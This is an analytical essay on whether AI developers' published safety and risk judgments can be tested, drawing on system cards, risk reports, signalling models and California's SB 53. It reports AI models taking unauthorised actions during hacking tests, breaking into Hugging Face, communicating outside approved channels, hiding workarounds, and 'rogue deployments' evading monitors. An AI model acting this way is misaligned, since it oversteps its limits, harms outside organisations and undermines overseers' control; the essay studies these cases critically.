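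Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous biological capabilities, but gave no human scores. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison somewhat favors Gemini, because the experts took a harder version of the virology test. In hacking tests, the model crossed an "early warning alert threshold", but Google DeepMind did not say what the threshold was, according to Stein-Perlman's earlier post, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*.

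Anthropic published thresholds, but mostly without explaining what they meant or which tests its conclusions depended on. In its report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it wrote that one set of biology tests was saturated and could no longer rule out danger. In its next report, on Claude 4, it wrote that its models were below the threshold on those tests and did not mention the earlier warning.

Meta concluded from low scores on a hacking benchmark that language models were unlikely to disrupt cyber attack and defence in their present state. It had not let the models reason step by step or use tools. When other researchers did, the score on one test rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman doesn't think the model was dangerous, but Meta's low scores could not have shown that it was safe.

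He described some of his examples as cherry-picked, so they show that these failures happen but not how often. A commenter on the June post defended very high thresholds, arguing that current tests don't require long-term memory or learning on the job and so overstate how useful a model would be in real life. This point is reasonable and fits STREAM's example, where a high score is only minor evidence of danger. But a company that takes this view still has to name evidence that would show danger, such as a trial in which novices do much better with the model's help than without it.

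None of the 13 comments was labeled as a reply from a company. The closest thing is in Stein-Perlman's earlier post, where he said that a "reasonable" person at Anthropic disagreed with him about counting only a model's first attempt at each software task. He did not give that person's argument and said he could not yet put it convincingly.

The companies' claims soon changed. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) notes that by late August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were all saying that their most powerful models might have dangerous biological capabilities and that safeguards would prevent misuse. Nothing the model does could refute that "might", and the same is true of "cannot rule out". Outsiders can test the safeguards instead, but only if the developer explains what they are supposed to block.

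Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI and especially Anthropic had done this reasonably well. Google DeepMind did not mention that it used filters to block dangerous answers. xAI said its model refused almost all harmful requests, yet the model did not refuse direct requests about making the nerve agent sarin. He allowed that xAI might have kept its safeguards narrow on purpose, but xAI's description was too vague to tell.

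### The policies behind the reports

Developers often conclude that a model is below a threshold in their own safety policy. If the policy does not define the threshold, a test result can't easily prove that conclusion wrong. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the policies of 12 companies in December 2025 on 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

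Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The thresholds often used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Most companies also kept discretion over major steps such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" and "as appropriate". A company that says it "may consider" a pause keeps that commitment whether or not it pauses. Stelling and colleagues conclude that such wording makes it hard to predict what a company will do, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its commitments.

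Stelling and colleagues also calculated the score of a hypothetical company that matched the best of the 12 companies on every criterion. It would get 51% overall and 75% for governance, but only 28% for analysing and evaluating risk, the part that includes thresholds. So a company that wants better governance can copy its competitors, but it will find few good examples of how to define acceptable risk. They suggest that methods for analysing risk may still be under development. That could excuse a poor estimate of the risk, but a company doesn't need a new method to say how much risk it would accept.

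These scores measure what companies wrote, not what they did, and graders relied on judgment. Low scores are also partly to be expected when comparing a young industry with others that have had decades of practice.

### Has practice improved?

Reporting has probably improved a little, mainly at Anthropic. Reed and colleagues recommended grading later reports in the same way, but nobody seems to have published STREAM grades for 2026 reports, so we can't directly compare them with earlier ones.

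The best sign of progress is the 85% cutoff that Anthropic set for its CoBench research test in August 2026. If STREAM covered AI research, this cutoff would probably get at least partial credit as a threshold. Outside reviewers have also begun to check whether reports give enough evidence for their claims, as METR does in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which covers part of Anthropic's February risk report. But METR notes that Anthropic relied substantially on nonpublic evidence, including internal tests and a staff survey.

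Other evidence suggests that companies have become less open. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* cites a 2025 index that gave developers an average of 40 out of 100 for transparency, clearly lower than the year before. The index covers many kinds of disclosure, so it reveals little about how often reports say what would prove them wrong. More relevantly, the paper finds that developers almost never publish the reasons for the thresholds they use when they summarise expert attempts to misuse a model. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, found in July 2026 that the largest companies had weakened key safety commitments, and it ranked Anthropic first with a C+.

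Researchers have been trying to agree on what reports should contain. In early 2026, a group called Evals-Consensus began a Delphi study, in which experts typically answer questions over several rounds and see a summary of each other's answers between rounds. According to the *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), the study followed a pre-registered protocol and sought participants from government, academia, industry and evaluation practice. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a systematic review of evaluation practices that fed into a Delphi study on consensus standards, apparently the same one.

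The *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (Romero, Orallo and colleagues, 2026) reported that Evals-Consensus had published its first guidance by June. The guidance recommends shared practices for building, documenting and maintaining tests and for reporting the results. Individuals and organisations from several sectors signed a statement of support. Their support for shared practices in general does not show that they would agree to require falsification conditions, which restrict a developer much more than, say, stating how many questions a test contains.

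Government institutes also agree more on principles than on details. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported that an international network of such institutes agreed that evaluators should test whole AI systems, not just models, but had not settled how. The lack of an agreed method matters more now that developers' claims depend on safeguards, which are part of the system around the model. Reporting conventions for biology are still being drafted. In August 2026, a year after STREAM, NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, described a new working group that would contribute to voluntary conventions. The group will compare published approaches in general terms but will not evaluate or certify individual models.

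## Have events tested any published judgment?

Readers can compare a report's conclusions with later events even if the report does not state what would prove it wrong. The table does this for six judgments from 2025 and 2026. They come from only three organisations, and most were chosen because something relevant happened afterwards, so they can't show how accurate such reports usually are.

| Judgment | What would have counted against it | What happened | Verdict |
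|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, spring 2025: its models are "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats | Nothing specific, because OpenAI set no date | In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, as a precaution | Unclear, though the warning was useful |
| Anthropic, February 2026: the sabotage risk is "very low but not negligible" | Nothing specific, though Anthropic listed circumstances in which its argument might no longer apply | A much more capable model arrived in April, and Anthropic later disclosed incidents involving newer models | None on the rating, but the argument expired |
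| Anthropic, February 2026: the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons is "very low but not negligible" | A serious gap in the safeguards behind the rating | Anthropic found such a gap and changed the rating to "low" | Too low, according to Anthropic |
| Anthropic, April 2026: Mythos Preview has no unknown tendencies that would increase the risk | A dangerous tendency in that model that Anthropic had not described | Mythos 5, a later model, took unauthorised actions during British tests in July | None |
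| METR, May 2026: rogue AI agents inside companies will become substantially harder to stop "in the coming months" | A later assessment that finds little change | METR has tentatively planned one for late 2026 | None yet |
| Anthropic's safety roadmap: internal testing will outdo the company's bug bounties by 1 January 2027 | A failed comparison, or none by the deadline | Anthropic declared the goal met on 19 October 2026 | Met, according to Anthropic |

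Only two of the six judgments have a clear verdict, and Anthropic gave both verdicts on its own judgments. The roadmap goal had a test and a deadline. The weapons rating had neither, but it depended on facts about safeguards that Anthropic could check. The other four lack an event, a threshold or a date that would settle them.

### A goal with a test and a deadline

Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap is a public list of safety goals, most with target dates. One goal was for Anthropic's internal red-teaming to produce more substantial findings than its bug bounties. Red-teaming means attacking one's own safeguards to find weaknesses, while bug bounties pay outsiders for finding them.

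To test this, the company compared an automated red-teaming system with participants in bounties held between April and September 2026. Both attacked three generations of Anthropic's biological weapons filters using the same eight questions, which gave 24 comparisons. The system beat the best human submission in 23 of them and matched it in the other. It needed 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties ran for weeks or months.

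Readers can still dispute whether Anthropic met its goal. In the August risk report, as thezvi quotes it, Anthropic said it aimed to outperform the "collective abilities" of the participants in its bounty programs. Beating the best submission on each question comes close to that, but the participants together may have found a wider variety of weaknesses. The comparisons also covered only biological weapons filters, and Anthropic had not yet published a detailed account when it declared success. But if the system had lost 15 of the 24 comparisons, Anthropic could hardly have declared the goal met.

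Other goals in the roadmap were much looser. Anthropic says it "broadly achieved" the substantive parts of a project on extreme security, whose deadline it had earlier moved from May to September, but put other work ahead of the matching physical security controls. It retired a goal about keeping its models in line with their constitution, which describes how they should behave, and admitted that some of the testing had been less extensive than it intended. These updates are candid, but when the company says it "broadly" achieved a goal, it is deciding for itself how much of the goal it can miss.

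Setting a date doesn't make a statement much easier to test if nearly any outcome is acceptable. Anthropic has promised to publish, by 15 January 2027, either a proposal on the pace of AI development or an explanation of why it decided against one, so it would break the promise only by publishing neither. The company also believes it is "plausible" that its systems could fully automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027, but that judgment wouldn't be proved wrong if they didn't.

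A roadmap goal is also easier to test than a risk rating. Anthropic could work towards the goal and measure the result against it within months, but it has no similar way to check whether the yearly chance of a catastrophe was very low.

### A rating that Anthropic corrected

Anthropic based its February rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons partly on filters that block dangerous requests. It later discovered that from May 2025 to April 2026 these filters had not covered the platforms where contractors converse with its models and rate their answers. According to The Next Web, about 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges. Anthropic said its February report had not considered the platforms as a source of risk, and it raised the rating for that period.

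Anthropic searched the conversations with a model, which flagged 1,197 as high-risk. All but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from red-teaming. Staff read the 62 and a random sample of 30 red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thought the gap was very unlikely to have raised the risk in the real world, but said it made similar undiscovered problems more likely.

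It is much easier to check whether a filter covers all the traffic than whether the chance of an attack is "very low". A report that lists the facts behind a rating therefore gives people something to refute, even if the rating is vague. In this case, though, only someone inside the company could have found the gap.

### When an argument expires

In its February report, Anthropic also listed 13 claims that its sabotage argument depended on, each with examples of circumstances that could undermine it. One precise example was deploying a new model in a risky setting where fewer than 25 technical staff could see what it was doing. Another was a score above 60% on SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a hidden harmful task without a monitor noticing.

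This improves on the reports of spring 2025 and comes close to giving falsification conditions. But Anthropic was explaining when its argument would stop applying to later models, and none of those circumstances would necessarily show that it had rated Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly.

At least one of the conditions on Anthropic's February list had almost certainly been met by April. Anthropic had said that its argument might fail for a model whose reasoning had improved by the equivalent of at least three months of progress at the early-2025 rate. When it assessed Mythos Preview, Anthropic said the model's lead over Opus 4.6 was larger than the gap between previous releases. It wrote a new assessment and concluded that the risk was higher. The list had served its purpose, but nobody learned whether the original rating was right.

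A vaguer item on the list leaves more room for interpretation. Under it, the argument would be in doubt if a model that had been through an alignment audit attempted an "unexpected and egregiously misaligned action" that could substantially increase the risk of sabotage. Anthropic disclosed in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that three of its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during tests. One of them, Claude Opus 4.7, continued after recognising that a target was real.

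Whether this meets the condition depends on what "egregiously" means. Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure. A month later, it said they also reflected two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both in earlier system cards, so it could argue that the behaviour was not "unexpected". It could also argue that intrusions into outside companies have little to do with sabotage of AI research. A critic could reasonably disagree after reading the same transcripts. A score of 70% on SHADE-Arena would have left much less room for disagreement.

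Anthropic's April assessment of Mythos Preview was less specific. In the section called "Observations that could change our risk assessment", Anthropic doesn't name any particular observation. It says only that many findings could make the assessment inapplicable to a future model, and that it would probably redo its analysis for new training runs that could plausibly change its conclusions.

A developer can also reword a condition before events settle it. Anthropic's threshold used to cover AI that could "significantly help" groups develop novel chemical and biological weapons. By August, according to The Next Web, it covered only AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic said its models might give relevant groups significant help but did not meet the new threshold. Under the old wording, Anthropic would have had to decide whether "might" was enough. The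 new wording may describe the danger better, and thezvi accepts it as a reasonable main scenario. In its roadmap, updated in October, Anthropic still promises stronger protections once a model can "significantly help" such groups.

### The same behaviour in a different model

In April, Anthropic concluded "with moderate confidence" that Mythos Preview had no unknown propensities that would increase alignment risk. In late July, UK AISI found that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test. The attempts failed and, as far as the institute knew, caused no real-world harm, according to its technical paper (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic confirmed that Mythos 5 was the Claude model involved.

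This is not a clear refutation, because Mythos 5 is a different model and Anthropic already knew about the behaviour. In April, it had reported that Mythos Preview occasionally ignored instructions and common-sense norms to get around obstacles, even when this could cause damage. The British incident seems to be a more serious case of the same behaviour.

The incident is better evidence against another judgment in the April assessment, where Anthropic said it did not believe this known tendency implied a significantly higher risk of significantly harmful actions. That belief is harder to defend if a later model with a similar tendency acts against real organisations, but it is not refuted, because the attempts failed and Anthropic did not specify how much harm would be significant.

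The word "unknown" also makes the original claim harder to disprove. Almost any new misbehaviour will resemble something in an earlier system card, and Anthropic did not explain how different it would have to be to count as unknown. A measured rate is easier to test. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview was dishonest about its workarounds, or tried to make them harder to notice, in fewer than 0.0002% of its completions (one in 500,000). Anyone with the same records and monitoring software could check that figure.

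### A breach that no system card covered

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The incident does not clearly prove any of OpenAI's published risk judgments wrong. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* adds that the models were operating under reduced safeguards.

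System cards cover released models, and the model most important to the breach had no public system card. The breach could therefore have happened even if every system card OpenAI had published was accurate.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In a letter to Anthropic about Anthropic's own incidents, US congressman Greg Casar (2026) writes, citing OpenAI's report, that an OpenAI team saw unauthorised communication between models in late May but nobody escalated it. If OpenAI had published a claim such as "our internal models do not communicate outside approved channels", the team's observation would have contradicted it, and somebody might have taken the observation more seriously. Risk reports that cover internal models create more opportunities for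 this kind of correction.

### When forecasters decide the outcome

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers internal models at four large developers. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected the "plausible robustness" of such deployments to increase substantially in the coming months.

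The Hugging Face breach is some evidence for METR's forecast, because the agents involved got past a company's controls. But OpenAI had started those agents itself for a test, and METR's forecast is about how well rogue agents could withstand attempts to find and stop them. METR's planned repeat of the exercise would test the forecast better, especially if it uses the same categories. Even then, METR would have to decide after seeing the results what counts as a substantial increase. It could have avoided this by giving, for instance, a 70% chance that its next assessment would find that agents could plausibly keep a rogue deployment running for a month.

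In spring 2025, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. A few months later, it treated ChatGPT agent as having reached that level. The timing makes the warning look good, and anyone who used it to prepare for stronger safeguards was right to do so. But OpenAI made that decision itself, as a precaution, and if it had waited two years to do so, it could still have said that its models had been on the cusp all along.

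### Incidents and quiet periods as evidence

A "low" rating for catastrophic risk can be correct even after several break-ins during tests, because a break-in is not a catastrophe. Even a catastrophe would not strictly refute the rating, since unlikely events sometimes happen, but incidents can change how much a reader should trust it.

In this invented example, a reader thinks a developer's controls are either sound, with a 0.1% yearly chance of catastrophe, or weak, with a 2% chance. The reader starts out 90% sure they are sound. The chance of a serious incident within six months is 10% if the controls are sound and 50% if they are weak.

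| What the reader learns after six months | Chance that the controls are weak | Average yearly risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet (the starting estimate) | 10% | 0.29% |
| An incident happened | 36% | 0.78% |
| No incident happened, and the reader would have heard of one | 6% | 0.21% |
| The reader heard of no incident, but would have had only a one-in-five chance of hearing of one | 9% | 0.28% |

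The incident nearly triples the estimated risk, to 0.78%, which many people would still call "low". Six months without a reported incident reduce the estimate by about a quarter if the reader would have heard of any incident, and hardly at all if most incidents stay hidden.

The earliest of Anthropic's undetected incidents happened in April 2026, and the company didn't find it until July, during a review it began after OpenAI's disclosure. Casar complains that nothing in Anthropic's answers to him suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anyone reassured by the lack of reported incidents that spring was relying on an incomplete record.

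When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6 in March, it agreed with the "very low" rating, but said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without major incidents. The later discoveries don't contradict METR's judgment, because they involved other models and began in April. METR told readers it was relying on the lack of incidents, but a few weeks of public use are much better at revealing frequent, obvious misbehaviour than rare sabotage whose effects might appear years later.

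A year without a catastrophe would be even weaker evidence about whether Anthropic's alignment assessments work. Redwood Research argues that models at the level of Mythos seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe, whatever the assessments find. If that is right, there would probably be no catastrophe whether the assessments were good or useless.

It is also hard to turn the incidents into a general rate. Anthropic found unauthorised access in six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500, while the British institute found unsanctioned actions in about one run in 12. The second rate is nearly 2,000 times the first, probably in large part because the conditions were so different. The British institute had deliberately given its agents internet access and examined a single evaluation. Anthropic counted every run it reviewed in which a model could have obtained access. Casar asked which models,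 dates and kinds of test those runs covered, and says Anthropic did not fully answer.

Even people inside Anthropic, who had far more information than outside readers, disagreed about what the incidents meant for the misalignment rating. Anthropic had an instance of Mythos 5 review its August risk report with access to internal documents and messages. According to The Next Web, the model wrote that the decision to raise the rating "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides.

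Anthropic made one claim about the incidents that an experiment could test. It said the safeguards on its publicly available models would have blocked the behaviour. Somebody could repeat the tests in a sealed environment with those safeguards switched on. If the safeguards failed even once to block the same actions, that would count heavily against the claim. Casar objects that no outsider can evaluate the claim while Anthropic withholds the logs. Anthropic has said it is planning an independent review by METR and has discussed giving METR all the transcripts, so METR may be able to check the claim.

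## Why might a developer prefer a judgment that cannot be checked?

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 2% chance that its new model will cause a serious accident within a year. It can publish that figure or write that the risk is "very low". The table gives invented payoffs for the two choices, with negative numbers representing blame from customers, officials and the press.

| What happens | The developer published "2%" | The developer published "very low" |
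|---|---|---|
| No accident | 0 | 0 |
| An accident | −10 | −4 |
| Average, if the chance is 2% | −0.20 | −0.08 |

If there is no accident, nobody rereads the report. If there is one, a developer that published a figure for the risk has to defend it. Critics can call the developer incompetent if the figure was low, or reckless if it was high, because a company that published 30% and released the model anyway knew the risk. A developer that wrote "very low" can reply that it never ruled an accident out. On these assumptions, a developer is better off with vague wording whenever an accident is possible.

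Readers could change the assumed difference in blame. They could announce in advance that they will take "very low" to mean 0.1%, so that a developer who means 2% has to say so or be blamed for a much worse estimate. They could also reward developers for publishing a number, whatever happens later. The reward would have to exceed the extra blame that the developer expects, which is 2% × 6 = 0.12 for a model with a 2% chance of an accident and 30% × 6 = 1.8 for one with a 30% chance. A small reward would therefore persuade developers with safer models to publish numbers, while those with dangerous models would keep writing "low".

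### Why readers may believe only rough messages

Even if nobody assigned blame, readers might have no reason to believe an exact number. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who knows more than the receiver and sends a message, after which the receiver makes a decision that affects both. A risk rating without a definition is close to what economists call cheap talk, meaning messages that are free to send, non-binding and unverifiable.

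In the standard example, a model's true safety is a number t between 0 (extremely dangerous) and 1 (completely safe), with every value equally likely. The reader chooses an action a, such as how freely to let people use the model, and wants it to match t. The developer wants the reader to treat the model as safer than it is by an amount b, called the bias. The reader loses (a − t)² and the developer loses (a − t − b)².

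Exact reports don't survive this conflict. With a bias of 0.05, a developer whose model is at 0.60 would report 0.65 if readers believed it. Readers who expect this would subtract 0.05, so the developer would add more, and the number would stop meaning anything. The developer can still say credibly which broad range its model falls in, provided that a developer on the border between two ranges likes both messages equally. That condition makes each range longer than the one below it by 4b. If there are N ranges and the shortest has length d, their lengths add up to Nd + 2N(N−1)b, which must equal 1. Since d has to be positive, the number of usable messages must satisfy

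2N(N−1)b < 1

A bias of 1/20 allows three messages, because the left side is 0.6 for three and 1.2 for four. A bias of 1/4 allows only one, because two messages would give exactly 1. A developer with a single message says the same thing whatever it has found, so the reader learns nothing. With a bias of 1/20, the three messages work like this:

| Message | Range of true safety | Reader's best action |
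|---|---|---|
| "Dangerous" | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| "Doubtful" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| "Safe" | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

A developer at the upper border, 0.467, would like the reader to act as if the model were at 0.517. That is 0.217 from both 0.30 and 0.73, so the developer gains nothing by sending one message rather than the other.

The reassuring message covers more than half the scale. Admissions of danger can be more specific because readers have less reason to suspect a developer of exaggerating danger it would like to play down. Anthropic's use of "very low" for models of widely differing ability at least fits this pattern.

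Rough messages also hurt the developer. Its average loss in this example is about 0.018, compared with 0.0025 if readers could trust exact reports. A developer that doesn't yet know its test results would therefore gain from an arrangement that makes exact reports believable, such as sending its thresholds and results to an independent body. After seeing a bad result, it would prefer to leave the arrangement, which is a reason to set one up before the results are known.

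People in experiments reveal more than the theory predicts. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2009) reports that senders shared less information as their interests diverged from the receivers', as Sobel and Crawford would expect, but still revealed more than was in their interest. A biased developer may likewise tell readers more than it has to.

The model also assumes that everyone knows where the ranges begin and end. It can explain why a developer would use three categories instead of a percentage, but not why the developer would leave them undefined. The wish to avoid blame explains that better, since a developer that published the range for "very low" would have to defend it after an accident.

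### When silence gives the author away

Some of what developers know, such as a test result, is easier to verify than a risk rating because an auditor can rerun the test. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* distinguishes cheap talk from models in which the sender can withhold information but cannot lie. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom argued in separate 1981 papers that when senders cannot lie, readers should treat silence as bad news.

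Suppose four developers put their yearly chance of a serious accident at 1%, 2%, 5% and 10%, and each can prove its figure. If all of them stay silent, a reader can only assume the average, 4.5%, so the developer at 1% does better by publishing. The average of the other three is 5.7%, so the developer at 2% publishes too. The average of the last two is 7.5%, so the developer at 5% also publishes, and readers can infer that the remaining developer is at 10%. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) describes the same process, known as unravelling, for companies that choose what to tell investors.

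If this worked for AI, officials could respond to "very low" by assuming the highest probability the phrase allows, and developers with better figures would hurry to publish them. This reasoning fails when readers can't tell whether the author has an estimate. Suppose there are eight developers. Four have the figures above, and four have never made an estimate but also have an average risk of 4.5%. The developers at 1%, 2% and 5% still publish. The five that don't publish have an average risk of (4 × 4.5% + 10%) / 5 = 5.6%, so the developer at 10% looks much safer than it is.

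Anthropic wrote in its August 2026 risk report that it had no consensus on a specific likelihood of harm from automated research, and outsiders can't tell whether individual employees had put numbers on it. A developer can exploit outsiders' lack of information by never asking its staff for probabilities, so that it can truthfully say it has none. Asking developers whether they made any numerical estimates, even ones they won't publish, would help readers interpret a report that gives none.

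Unravelling can also fail if the author is unsure what the audience wants, which is the subject of the CLS Blue Sky Blog post. Evaluation reports have a very mixed audience. A high score on a hacking test may worry an official but attract a customer who needs help with computer security, so a company may not know whether publishing the score would help it.

Readers may not be suspicious enough of what a report leaves out. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) describes an experiment in which senders could disclose or withhold private information. They disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers trusted silence too much unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of AI risk reports get almost no feedback about catastrophic risk, so they have little chance to learn from experience to be more suspicious.

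An author can also mislead by choosing which true facts to show. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) gives the example of a furnace salesman who shows a chart of one model's favourable lifetime costs. A sensible buyer would wonder what other charts the salesman left in his bag, and a reader of a system card can similarly wonder which tests the developer left out.

### Looking competent

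Authors also want to seem good at their jobs. In 1990 David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein used this motive to explain why managers copy each other's investments. If good managers tend to notice the same things, a manager who is wrong alone looks worse than one who is wrong with everyone else. A developer that publishes "3%" while its competitors publish "low" similarly risks being wrong alone.

In 2006, Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen published a study of experts who want to appear well informed. They found that such experts usually have a reason not to report exactly what they have observed, and that readers can believe only part of what they say. This incentive can favour vague wording.

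Suppose officials think a model has a 5% chance of causing an accident and its evaluator has a 50% chance of being good. Good evaluators are right 90% of the time and bad ones 50%, and evaluators don't know which kind they are. If this evaluator's tests point to danger, the chance of an accident is still only about 11% because accidents are rare, so a warning will probably look like a false alarm.

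| What the evaluator writes | Average chance officials will later give that the evaluator is good |
|---|---|
| "Dangerous" | 22% |
| "We cannot rule out danger" | 50% |
| "Safe" | 59% |

The calculation assumes that officials take each report at face value. "We cannot rule out danger" fits either outcome, so it doesn't change the evaluator's reputation. Writing "safe" would be best for that reputation, but an honest evaluator won't do it. Of the two remaining options, the vague phrase is much better for the evaluator than an honest warning.

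An evaluator whose tests had pointed to safety would have had no reason to hedge, because it could have written "safe" and expected 63%. Officials who understood this would treat the vague phrase as a warning. But some evaluators write it because their tests were inconclusive, and a worried evaluator can pass for one of them, just as the developer at 10% passed for one with no estimate.

### What a firm finding can cost

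Under their own safety policies, developers may have to take expensive precautions if they find that a model is dangerous. Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) is the best account of how this affects the people who write the assessments. Karnofsky led the rewriting of Anthropic's policy, but he gives his own views, not the company's.

Anthropic's old policy required much stronger protections once a model could help create novel biological weapons or greatly speed up AI research. These protections were generally understood to include security against attacks by governments. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve this in time without a pause, potentially of years, or something with a similar effect. He thought declaring that a model had either capability "could be extremely damaging to the company" and would bring little public benefit. He felt "an enormous amount of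 pressure" to conclude that models lacked these capabilities and that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think this pressure led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis published by GovAI, Williams and Freund agree that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from declaring that it had crossed a threshold. They add that the policy's escape clause, which let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones, would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little to existing risk, even if they added a lot.

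This pressure favours reassuring findings, which can be precise. Whether it also favours vague ones depends on what a policy requires the developer to prove. If safeguards are required only when the developer finds that a model is dangerous, it can avoid them by saying it is unsure. But if the policy requires safeguards unless the developer can show that the model is safe, a developer that is unsure must apply them. Anthropic was under the second kind of policy in May 2025, when it activated stronger protections because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk from biological and chemical weapons was low. According to Karnofsky, nine months later it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high, despite running a large randomised trial.

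Anthropic removed much of this pressure in February 2026, when its new policy dropped the implied commitment to pause. Karnofsky expected the change to make risk reports easier to write honestly, because they would only have to describe the risk and no longer show that the company had met a standard. If fear of triggering a pause had been the main reason for the vague ratings, the ratings should have become more precise. But the sabotage rating kept almost the same wording, and the August report still used words without a scale.

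The ratings did change direction, and by August Anthropic had raised several of them. One would expect this if the company had less to lose than before by reporting bad news honestly. But it had also learned of new incidents and a gap in its filters, which could explain the increases without any change in incentives.

The new policy is also looser than the old one. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi complains that "precise language becomes vague language, throughout." The policy recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that certain risks are under control, and he points out that Anthropic would presumably judge the strength of its own argument. A developer that dislikes the consequences of crossing a threshold can remove the consequences or make the threshold vaguer, and Anthropic seems to have done some of both.

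### California's ban on false statements

A published estimate may also be used against a developer in court. A plaintiff could quote "2%" to show that the company foresaw an accident, or a regulator could argue that the company knew the figure was too low. California's SB 53, enacted on 29 September 2025, creates a specific risk of the second kind.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the law in AGORA's online collection of AI laws, bars developers of the most advanced models from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from those models, or about how they manage that risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in certain ways, to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million also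 may not make false or misleading statements about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The ban does not cover a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

Only the Attorney General can seek penalties from a large developer, up to $1 million for each violation. Legislators reduced the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exception in the same set of amendments, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

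One reader of *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a summary on an online forum, argued that any ban on false statements about catastrophic risk gives companies a reason to avoid the subject. Another replied that it would be hard to prove that a company had acted in bad faith. The first reader thought that saying nothing was probably safer still, especially in interviews and blog posts, where the law doesn't require companies to discuss risk. Others pointed out that the law requires companies to publish summaries of their risk assessments, so they can't stay silent altogether. But those summaries can still be vague, for example by describing a risk only as "low".

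When a developer states a probability, the clause probably does little harm and may even favour precision. An accident would not make an estimate of 2% false, and a developer that had published its reasoning would have good evidence that the estimate was honest and reasonable. Vague wording carries its own legal risk, because the law also forbids misleading statements. If a company's own staff put a risk at 5% and the company publishes "very low", the internal figure could be used against it. The law also protects employees who assess such risks if they report a violation. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* describes the law's major success as widening the range of safety issues that employees can report. A company could respond by publishing the 5% figure or by making sure that nobody writes such a figure down.

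The clause is more likely to discourage plain statements of fact. Readers most need claims like "Our filters cover all traffic", but such claims can later prove false. The good-faith exception should protect an honest mistake, such as Anthropic's failure to notice that its filters missed its contractor platforms, but a cautious lawyer might still prefer "we apply filters where appropriate".

SB 53 gives developers the strongest reason to be vague about promises. A large developer can owe a penalty for failing to follow its own framework, and the law's good-faith exception covers only statements, so a framework that promises less is safer for the developer. thezvi asks whether Anthropic calls its roadmap items "public goals" rather than commitments so that it can avoid violating SB 53 or New York's similar law, but he offers no evidence that this is the reason. Williams and Freund note that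 Anthropic has a separate framework for its legal duties, which makes this explanation less convincing.

California's law can't be the main cause of vague wording. OpenAI published its "on the cusp" warning about biological threats months before the state enacted the law. The penalty for one violation is also at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, although the publicity might cost much more.

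### Could there be innocent explanations?

Developers might write vaguely for reasons other than avoiding blame, most obviously because they don't know how large the risk is. Karnofsky describes a "grey zone" in which a company can show neither that a risk is low nor that it is high, and he expects Anthropic to stay in it for a long time. The inconclusive trial supports him. But a developer that is uncertain can still publish a wide range, such as "between 0.1% and 10%", and developers rarely do. A company might reasonably fear that journalists would quote only the 10%, but that is a fear of blame, so uncertainty alone does not explain why developers rarely publish ranges.

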